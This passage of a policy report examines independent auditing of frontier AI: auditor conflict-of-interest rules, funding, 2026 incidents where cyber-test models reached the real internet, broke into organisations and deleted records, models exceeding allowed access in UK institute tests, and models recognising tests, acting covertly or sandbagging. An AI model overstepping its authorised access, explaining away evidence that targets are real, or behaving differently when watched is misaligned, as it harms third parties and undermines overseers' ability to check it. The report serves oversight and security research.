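The law's rule on financial interests is also vague, because the law doesn't define the term. The rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it's less clear whether a joint business venture counts. The law also has no cooling-off period, so someone could leave a developer and audit it the next month.

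### How California checks auditors

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not assign to an audit anyone who held a position of responsibility in the area under audit during the previous 12 months. While auditing a company, individual auditors may not discuss employment with it. A firm may not audit systems that it helped to design or run.

Legislators weakened these rules before they passed the bill. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start talks about a job there within days of signing a favourable report. The earlier version also restricted the disclosure of confidential information, so companies will now have to rely on contracts to protect it.

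Accountants with a California licence can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If the state finds that one of them has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids duplicate regulation, and accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest. But their standards don't cover how to test a model, and a large accounting firm may find it easier to comply with the law than a nonprofit with more relevant knowledge would.

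The state's powers over auditors depend on complaints. The law doesn't require routine inspections or repeat audits, and outsiders who see only a published summary will rarely know enough to complain. Complaints are most likely to come from an auditor's employees, and the law bars the auditor from punishing them for reporting.

SB 813 could eventually provide closer oversight. The state must develop procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents facts, has conflicts of interest or suffers lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding. The criteria don't exist yet, though, and the working groups that help write them must include engineers from AI companies.

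No company has to use a designated organisation. The law gives companies a modest incentive to do so, because a court must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, but not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. Illinois developers might also hire a designated organisation to show that their auditor is competent. If enough of them did, California would in effect be checking the auditors whom Illinois requires.

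### The EU code and American federal policy

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for model evaluations instead of annual compliance audits. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before and after release. The company chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

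The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exemption is understandable in a new field, but it gives a company little reason to help more evaluators become qualified.

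Signing the code is voluntary, although Brundage and colleagues say signatories are presumed to comply with the AI Act. In January 2026 they listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that hadn't signed. The code creates no body to license or inspect evaluators. But the AI Act lets the European Commission bypass the company's choice by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

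The United States has no federal equivalent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and OpenAI counts its four embedded assessments towards the accord, though the company chose the assessors and set their tasks. An accord that accepts this does little to settle who counts as independent.

Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply with federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary promise would be unlikely to qualify. The package from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan is a greater threat to the state's audits because it would replace state safety laws for frontier AI. If Congress passes it in that form, the Illinois requirement could end before the first audit begins.

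### How evaluators are funded now

Most evaluators are funded by donations, payments from AI companies or both, according to Brundage and colleagues. Around the end of 2025, they estimated that METR had 21–50 employees and Apollo Research had 15–20. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on testing frontier AI for safety.

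METR's $71 million in new commitments helps it refuse company fees, but relying on donations makes it dependent on donors. Donors who worry about AI may prefer evaluators who find dangers, while donors with shares in AI companies may prefer those who don't. Publishing the names of large donors would let readers judge these possible biases themselves.

Investors are a third source of money. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, raised $50 million in 2025 from a group of investors that included Anthropic. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the Illinois law would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not from auditing OpenAI, even though Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor.

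Brundage and colleagues discuss several other ways to pay for audits. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about the largest disasters. Businesses that use AI in sensitive work could also pay, or a regulator could collect money from developers and hire the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

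A pool run by a regulator comes closest to the system in Gujarat, and developers could easily afford it. Ten audits at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year. Every company covered by the Illinois law has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million share would be less than 0.2% of its revenue. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering SB 315 among large developers. It could collect audit fees the same way, but under the current law each developer pays its own auditor.

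### Whether strict rules would leave enough auditors

The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. They may own shares in one developer, have friends at another and want to work for a third. Rules that excluded all of them could leave audits to independent people who don't know what to look for.

Brundage and colleagues accept that qualified people are scarce and suggest different rules for different roles. Someone who has recently left a developer could work on one technical question as a subcontractor, while a lead auditor without such ties controls the scope and signs the conclusions. A dishonest firm could appoint a lead auditor who just signs what the subcontractor writes. A personal signature, which the Illinois law requires, makes that riskier for the lead auditor. AB 1405 requires the auditor's signature, but the auditor can be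 a firm.

More people could also learn to do AI audits. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation with several tiers and extra training for academics, who often have the technical skills and don't depend on an AI company for their jobs. Large audit firms could form teams with specialists in biology or hacking. Many companies already hire outsiders to test their ordinary computer security, so there is already a workforce for that part of an audit.

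Legal risk is another obstacle. If a model causes a disaster after a favourable audit, victims may sue the auditor, whose fee was tiny compared with the damage. Small evaluators might therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. This protection must not cover careless work, or it would remove one of the few penalties for a bad audit.

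The late start in Illinois gives evaluators about a year and a half to prepare after the law's signing. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors practice. Unlike the EU code, the Illinois law makes no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor. If there are too few good auditors by 2028, developers will have to compete for them or hire weaker firms, and Illinois has no inspector to notice if an auditor is weak.

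## Security failures involving outside contractors and testers in 2026

Outsiders who check a model need accounts, and many also build their own test systems. Both the accounts and the test systems led to security failures in 2026. In April, unauthorised users accessed a restricted Anthropic model with a contractor's credentials. In tests that one outside company ran from January onwards, models from four developers got onto the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Tighter account controls might have kept the unauthorised users out, but they wouldn't have stopped a model that found an open internet connection.

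### How unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small set of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model for cybersecurity work. Members of a private online forum were using the model the same day. Bloomberg first reported the forum's access on 21 April, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*.

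One member of the forum worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to gain access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) says the group guessed the model's online location from what they knew about earlier Anthropic models and from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

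The group had access for at least two weeks. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. The group claimed to have used other Anthropic models too, though reportedly none of them for hacking. The reports describe the group using models, not copying their weights, so it apparently had the same black-box access as an ordinary customer, but to a model that wasn't generally available.

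Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems, but this was a preliminary statement made while its investigation was still under way.

Anthropic probably didn't discover the breach itself. Someone familiar with the group told Bloomberg about it and provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. Anthropic's spokesperson then said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access". If the company learned of the breach from journalists, its monitoring had failed to detect two weeks of unauthorised use of one of its most restricted models.

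### Whether the contractor was an evaluator

SiliconANGLE reported that the contractor did evaluation work for Anthropic. Anthropic called it only a "third-party vendor", and none of these reports identifies it as an independent safety evaluator such as METR. AI companies also pay contractors to rate their models' answers, a kind of evaluation that doesn't require independence from the company.

The breach is good evidence that a person with legitimate access can pass it on to others, and that a developer may not notice. It does little to show that safety evaluators are careless, because the same thing could have happened with a data-labelling contractor or an employee. OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers, for example, began with a suspected leak by staff. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted by IANS, found the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and considered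 it a basic failure of supplier security.

Ordinary supplier rules might not have prevented the misuse, though. OpenAI requires its suppliers to disable a worker's credentials within one business day after the worker leaves, ask for a second proof of identity at login, and review access rights at least every quarter. The forum member apparently still worked for the contractor, so the first rule wouldn't have applied. A second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful, but an account's owner can still help friends log in. A quarterly review could easily miss two weeks of misuse. To catch this group quickly, Anthropic or the contractor would have had to notice that a valid account was being used in unusual ways.

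### Tests that reached real organisations

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. It often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. For these tests, developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the model itself can do. The tests are safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

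In some of Irregular's tests, the prompt told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Some of the models then attacked real systems. One reason was that a real company had the same name as the fictional target.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models were also involved.

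In August, before METR began its investigation, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed while preparing material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that it then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found no other case as serious.

The table shows what each developer disclosed about Irregular's tests.

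| Developer | Made public | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July; the fourth incident later | Broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents. One model took user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website and used credentials found there to operate it |
| Meta | Early August | Hacked an outside company's system |
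| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies' systems in May |

Irregular says all these disclosures concern the same issue, which began with a single test scenario. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, infers that the story is largely about managing suppliers rather than models' abilities. But Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and its cases go back to January, while Google's date from May. The incidents are "one issue" only in that the same kind of mistake left the machines online each time.

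### Responsibility for the open connection

Irregular built the test environments and should have isolated them. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that the isolation had not been set up as intended and blamed human error and time pressure. Lahav called the repair "very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it the same day, but nobody had noticed the January incident for more than six months.

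Irregular was under severe time pressure. It says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more, less than the four days SecureBio got to test Astra. Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that belonged to a real but little-known website, and its usual check for such overlaps missed this.

Anthropic accepts part of the blame. It says the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies, and that either could have checked the connection beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. Neither did so adequately, even though Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access. Anthropic says it is handling the repairs as if it were solely responsible.

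Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to find afterwards. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are already full of attacks. This explains why reviewers missed them, but not why nobody checked before the tests began whether the machines were online.

The models also contributed to the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but after a fuller analysis it concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how well these figures predict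 behaviour on the real internet. Still, they are a reason not to blame the incidents entirely on the supplier, because a more cautious model would have done less damage through the same open connection.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

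### A similar failure at the UK AI Security Institute

In July, the AI Security Institute had trouble with a test in which it deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as real attackers would. The institute told the models which networks they could attack and named some systems as off limits, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

OpenAI (2026) says in a 4 August post that the institute found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission but apparently did no harm. The others involved another developer's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

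The institute began this test on 25 July. It had taken a greater risk than Irregular intended to take, but its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

### How Irregular's clients controlled disclosure

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported that on 7 August, a week after Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular declined to say whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Constantin reports that Irregular had already told all the affected developers in late July. The public did not learn that Google was among them for another six weeks.

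In its August account, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers. Google's confirmation came about a month later. The account also gives few details that outsiders could check. One critic told The Record that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader", because it lacked dates, the names of those responsible for the repairs, and criteria for judging whether the repairs had worked.

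If a test harms a third party, the contract could require the testing company to publish the incident within a fixed time, without details of the model, unless the developer has already done so. Testing companies have good reasons to keep their clients' secrets, and developers would be unlikely to hire one that didn't, but the fact that a test harmed a third party is not a trade secret. Without such a requirement, a tester that depends on its clients for income will usually let them decide when to tell the public.

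### Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, and Reuters reported on 31 August that they had resumed. It had also briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices it now expects of every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

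1. Run cyber tests by default in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment.
2. Verify this setup before every evaluation.
3. If a test needs the internet, work out with Anthropic whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
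4. Before the real test, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access.
5. Confirm that the task can be solved, because models often look for other ways to complete an impossible one.
6. State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed and where the network limits are. Write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
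7. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. If the model exceeds the limits, end the test and alert a person.

The full list applies to partners that run cyber tests with their own tools or environments, and Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" testers to commit to these practices. Its later assessment describes requirements that partners must meet before running such tests.

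The second condition alone would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, since nobody meant the machines to be online. Monitoring is a less certain safeguard. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation.

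The third condition could affect evaluators' independence. Both Lahav and the AI Security Institute have argued that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled internet access. Under Anthropic's conditions, an evaluator must discuss that access with the company whose model it is testing. Anthropic could have an honest security reason to object, but without internet access the model might look less capable than it is. Evaluators should therefore be free to report that they wanted a more realistic test and couldn't run it.

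### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI did not publish a comparable list of duties for outside testers in August. In its post of 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to their work in the following weeks, including:

- how it identifies higher-risk evaluations
- how it and the tester agree on the scope
- how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards
- what it expects for isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and stopping a test
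- how testers report incidents and whom they alert

These were the right subjects, but a tester couldn't tell from the post what it would have to do differently.

The stricter rules that OpenAI announced on 18 August apply to its own research and testing systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they require or introduce:

- stronger isolation for work that runs code written by a model or other untrusted code
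- network barriers designed so that one successful break-in isn't enough to reach the internet
- fewer permanent access rights, better security logs and continuous tests of the barriers with simulated attacks
- automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools

If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

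Outside testers would find it hard to copy this system. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The first stage also examines a model's internal activity, which testers with black-box access can't see. OpenAI could run the monitors for them, but it could then watch their tests as they happened. An agreement could limit this by letting OpenAI see only the alerts until testing ends.

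### Whether outside testing is the weak point

In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It now says that this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". All four of Anthropic's serious incidents happened in environments that one partner built.

Developers' reliance on a few specialists makes this worse, because one specialist's mistake can affect several companies. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) describes Irregular as one of the few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have had few alternatives, both said they were still working with Irregular.

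By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI ran itself, and they escaped through an unknown software flaw, not a connection that someone had left open. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit alleges the attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". Willison (2026) reports that after a breach involving Medicare, OpenAI added monitoring so that staff could intervene immediately and stop training.

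Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own test environments, the same type of mistake as in Irregular's. Models had used several of them, but none led to a break-in elsewhere, because Anthropic had either better luck or better barriers in its own tests.

These cases can't show whether outside tests fail more often than internal ones, because that would require knowing how many comparable tests each side ran. Internal failures may also be easier to hide, since at least one other organisation knows what happened in an outside test, even if it discloses little, as Irregular did.

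Bringing all cyber tests in-house would therefore be a poor remedy, because developers would lose the outsiders' independent results and still have to contain the same models. A better remedy would be for someone other than the builder of a test environment to check it before a model runs there. Developers and outside evaluators could check each other's environments. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by asking outside assessors to test how its agents interact with access controls and isolated environments, as Constantin reported in September.

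## Limiting leaks when outsiders get deep access

Companies fear break-ins, but they also fear that an evaluator will learn how a model works and that the knowledge will reach a competitor. This is one reason Anthropic generally doesn't share model architecture with METR's embedded team. The simplest protection is to share less, but that weakens the evaluation. Companies can instead use controls that let an evaluator work with a secret while making it harder to leak.

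### Seven security risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map what can go wrong when outsiders evaluate a closed model, one whose weights the developer doesn't release. It published its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), in May. The taskforce held three online workshops in late 2025, and the project drew on 39 experts from frontier companies, evaluation organisations, government and civil society. Google funded the work and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, though evaluators with the opposite interest also took part.

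The report distinguishes seven risks:

1. Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models.
2. Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model. US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the hardware and software in its AI data centres.
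3. Model manipulation: someone changes the model itself. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, claimed to have trained an open model on data about malware.
4. Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets around the safety controls without changing the model. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data.
5. Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network.
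6. Credential compromise: someone obtains another person's login details. In 2025 attackers stole login tokens from a sales chatbot and used them to take data from the companies that had installed it.
7. Access persistence: an account keeps working after the evaluation ends. An evaluator who finished in March might still be able to query the company's models in June.

Hurel and colleagues add weaponisation, such as using a model to write ransomware, as a possible result of the other seven.

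Only the LLaMA example began with a developer giving outside researchers a model to study. Hurel and colleagues admit that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Their example of access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public, which is closer to accidental exposure.

### How RUSI rates the risks

The report's main tool is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The report's summary lists six broad types of access, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and training data from evaluation data.

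| Type of access | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials |
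| Configuration, such as the system prompt | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials |
| Tools and connected systems | Persistence | Safety bypass |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

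Hurel and colleagues consider the right to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, and rate access to questions and evaluation results the least dangerous overall. But every type carries some risk, since even an ordinary account can help an attacker prepare a more serious attack.

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean that the attack is likely. Read access to the weights gets a "high" rating for theft whether the evaluator has them on a laptop in a café or on a locked machine in a guarded room.

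The ratings are expert judgements based on research, reported incidents and the workshops. Nobody has measured how often evaluators leak, so the ratings can't be converted into probabilities. The matrix also has at least one odd gap, because it marks credential compromise as not applicable to tools and connected systems, even though access to these can include login tokens and an earlier table in the report links the two. The report focuses on people and largely leaves out models that misbehave on their own, so it offers little guidance on the 2026 tests in which models attacked real systems.

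### How different secrets leak

A single leak can expose all of a model's weights, and the company can't cancel a stolen copy. But the files are large, so it can slow the theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would put every system that needs the weights, including those for studying a model's internals, on isolated networks that limit how much data can leave. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days.

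Query access leaks a model gradually, because distillation needs many answers. The company can cap the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns, but a thorough capability test may need thousands of queries, so a strict cap can stop honest evaluators too.

Each query reveals more about a model when evaluators can see its internal signals. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations (the values a model computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how changes inside the model would affect its output) can help someone reverse-engineer parts of the model. The company can reduce this risk by having evaluators analyse the signals on its servers and take away only the results.

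The company may worry more about revealing how it selects training data than about revealing the text itself. A full description of how it filters and mixes the data could save a competitor months of experiments, while a list of excluded topics gives away little.

Design knowledge is the hardest to control because it stays in an evaluator's memory. She can return her laptop and delete her notes, but she will still know that a certain training method worked. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies could inadvertently carry such knowledge between them. For example, if she asks a competitor's engineers whether they have considered that method, they may infer that it is worth trying.

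Credentials are short enough to paste into a chat by mistake, and anyone who has them can use all of the account's access. But the company can cancel them within seconds of learning about the leak.

### How much access evaluators need

Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time separately, so a company can be generous with one and strict with another. They divide information into four types: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own evaluations, and its safety measures. For each type, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. A company worried about leaking its training methods could let evaluators study the model's activations but tell them only which topics it had excluded from the training data.

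The three aspects also affect one another. An evaluator with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports, while access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short visit. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one aspect can replace another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, for example, may be very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the full training data.

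They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with much greater abilities, and white-box access when abilities jump sharply and the launch decision depends on the evaluation. In January 2026 they thought companies could already offer grey-box access without serious security risks. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Apollo Research wants deeper access to become standard when evaluators check whether people could lose control of a model. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, argues that black-box results are no longer reliable because models recognise tests. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's written thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert actions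 from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading a model's written thoughts doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, although the model wrote this down in only 0.8%.

Apollo evaluates models for the frontier companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its examples come from the developers or from joint work with them. They are good evidence that the methods find things black-box tests miss, but they don't show how much outsiders would add by repeating the work. Apollo proposes that outsiders get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This rule is sensible because outsiders can't properly check a result if they can't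 use the method that produced it.

Apollo's requests also carry less risk of theft than the term "white-box" suggests. Apollo asks for the model's unedited reasoning, versions with weaker safety measures, fine-tuning and activations, all of which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box or grey-box access. Only its request for steering, which means changing the model's internal state while it runs, clearly counts as white-box. An evaluator could get all of this access through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

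A partial view of a model's internals may be enough for some tasks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes small detectors trained to recognise lies by four open models. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. With 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internal layers, the detectors averaged 0.90. With access to the layer closest to the output, they averaged 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using all 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although one model was an exception.

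A company could therefore begin by sharing one layer instead of the whole model. But such detectors shouldn't be trusted too much. In the same experiments, with full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. Goyal and colleagues also found that more access sometimes made results on new types worse.

### What the safeguards cost evaluators

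Evaluators who work on the company's premises and hardware can't easily take files away. During METR and Redwood Research's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, OpenAI escorted the two researchers and gave them devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Such visits are slow if evaluators can't use their own tools or work in the evening. Escorts also see which employees the evaluators talk to, which may make those employees less frank.

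*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes on-site work as the most secure option, but as unfeasible as a general rule without international agreements, because governments might fear espionage by foreign evaluators. METR has since shown that on-site evaluation can work by voluntary agreement, at least between American organisations.

Accounts that expire automatically stop outside evaluators from keeping access indefinitely. But they can also lock an evaluator out when she needs to repeat a test because a reviewer has questioned the result. The company should keep the tested version of the model, even after a newer one replaces it, and reopen the evaluator's account on request.

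Logs record who opened which file and what they asked the model. This discourages leaks and helps trace them, but logs can't record what someone remembers. Logs also show the company what an evaluator is investigating. If she opens every file about one failed monitor, managers can work out what her report will say weeks before they see a draft. They might repair the monitor, which would be good, but they might also prepare a rebuttal or find out who is helping her.

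Logs of test questions can also reveal an evaluation's content to the developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer with this knowledge could train a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, on those particular tasks. This can also happen by accident if the questions end up in training data. One reasonable compromise is for security staff or an outside custodian to keep the logs and open them only after an alert or a suspected leak. RUSI's list of controls has the developer alone review query patterns, and doesn't cover how this could affect the evaluator's independence.

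Separated teams reduce the risk that secrets reach a competitor through an evaluator's other work. Brundage and colleagues define a clean team as people who see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. This separation means that fewer colleagues can check the team's analysis, as with METR's information barrier at Anthropic, and it makes companies harder to compare. RUSI's list also includes non-compete clauses. A small evaluator could lose most of its clients if such a clause kept it from working for other developers.

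Confidentiality contracts deter leaks and allow the company to sue, but they can't physically prevent leaks, and the company may struggle to prove that a competitor's idea came from an evaluator's memory. A broad contract can also frighten an evaluator out of reporting a danger, so Tlaie and Farrell insist that such contracts must not weaken whistleblower protections. RUSI recommends contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, but for some audits this could conflict with the record-keeping rule in California's AB 1405.

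### Running tests without receiving the weights

Secure remote computation can protect both sides' secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. One of them starts the enclave, usually at a cloud provider.
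2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can hide secret passages if the enclave confirms that these use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

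The developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't receive the weights. In a pilot, AVERI tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way with private questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time the technology had protected both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's private test. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only five rows of test data and GPT-2, a small, old model.

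They estimated that the method added less than 5% to the computation required. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles. Because both sides must approve the code, the method suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended investigation. An evaluator who wants to follow up on a strange answer with a new test may have to wait for another approval.

The pilot also required considerable trust in Google, where many of the paper's authors work. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI accepted that not all of it could be inspected or restricted to approved operations. Google also ran the cloud service and the system that verified the fingerprint. The arrangement therefore protected well against test questions accidentally entering training data, but less well against a developer determined to read them. An independent cloud provider and verifier would help. Larger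 models will also need enclaves that span many machines, which Trask and colleagues have yet to build.

Other techniques are less mature. Homomorphic encryption, for example, would allow calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for large language models.

### Access for a biology test

Suppose a biosecurity group is testing whether a new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The group needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse such questions, with the filters off, and access to its unedited reasoning. It should also know which biology topics the company removed from the training data. If the company removed a lot, the group needs to fine-tune the model on a small set of biology texts to see how easily someone could restore the missing ability. It doesn't need the weights, the architecture or the company's training methods.

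RUSI rates the risk of accidental exposure from query access as low. The risk is high in this test because the answers may explain how to make a weapon. RUSI says its ratings are open to reclassification in cases like this.

The group could begin by running its fixed questions in an enclave, so that the company never sees them. Three named testers could then question the model freely through accounts that need a physical security key and expire after 25 working days. The fixed questions should come first because the company would log the free questioning, and those logs could reveal what the fixed questions are about. The testers should keep the transcripts on encrypted machines without an internet connection, and tell the company within hours if they find something that could immediately help an attacker.

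The lawyers and code reviewers should finish before the 25 days begin. Otherwise the group could easily spend half its time waiting for permission to start.

### Access for a check on hidden abilities

Suppose the model does surprisingly badly in the biology test. It may lack knowledge about viruses, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers that don't contain the facts needed for the other questions. If its score then jumps from 30% to 70%, it probably had much of the knowledge already. The evaluator can also look for signs in its activations that it recognises the test, suppress those signals, and see whether the score rises.

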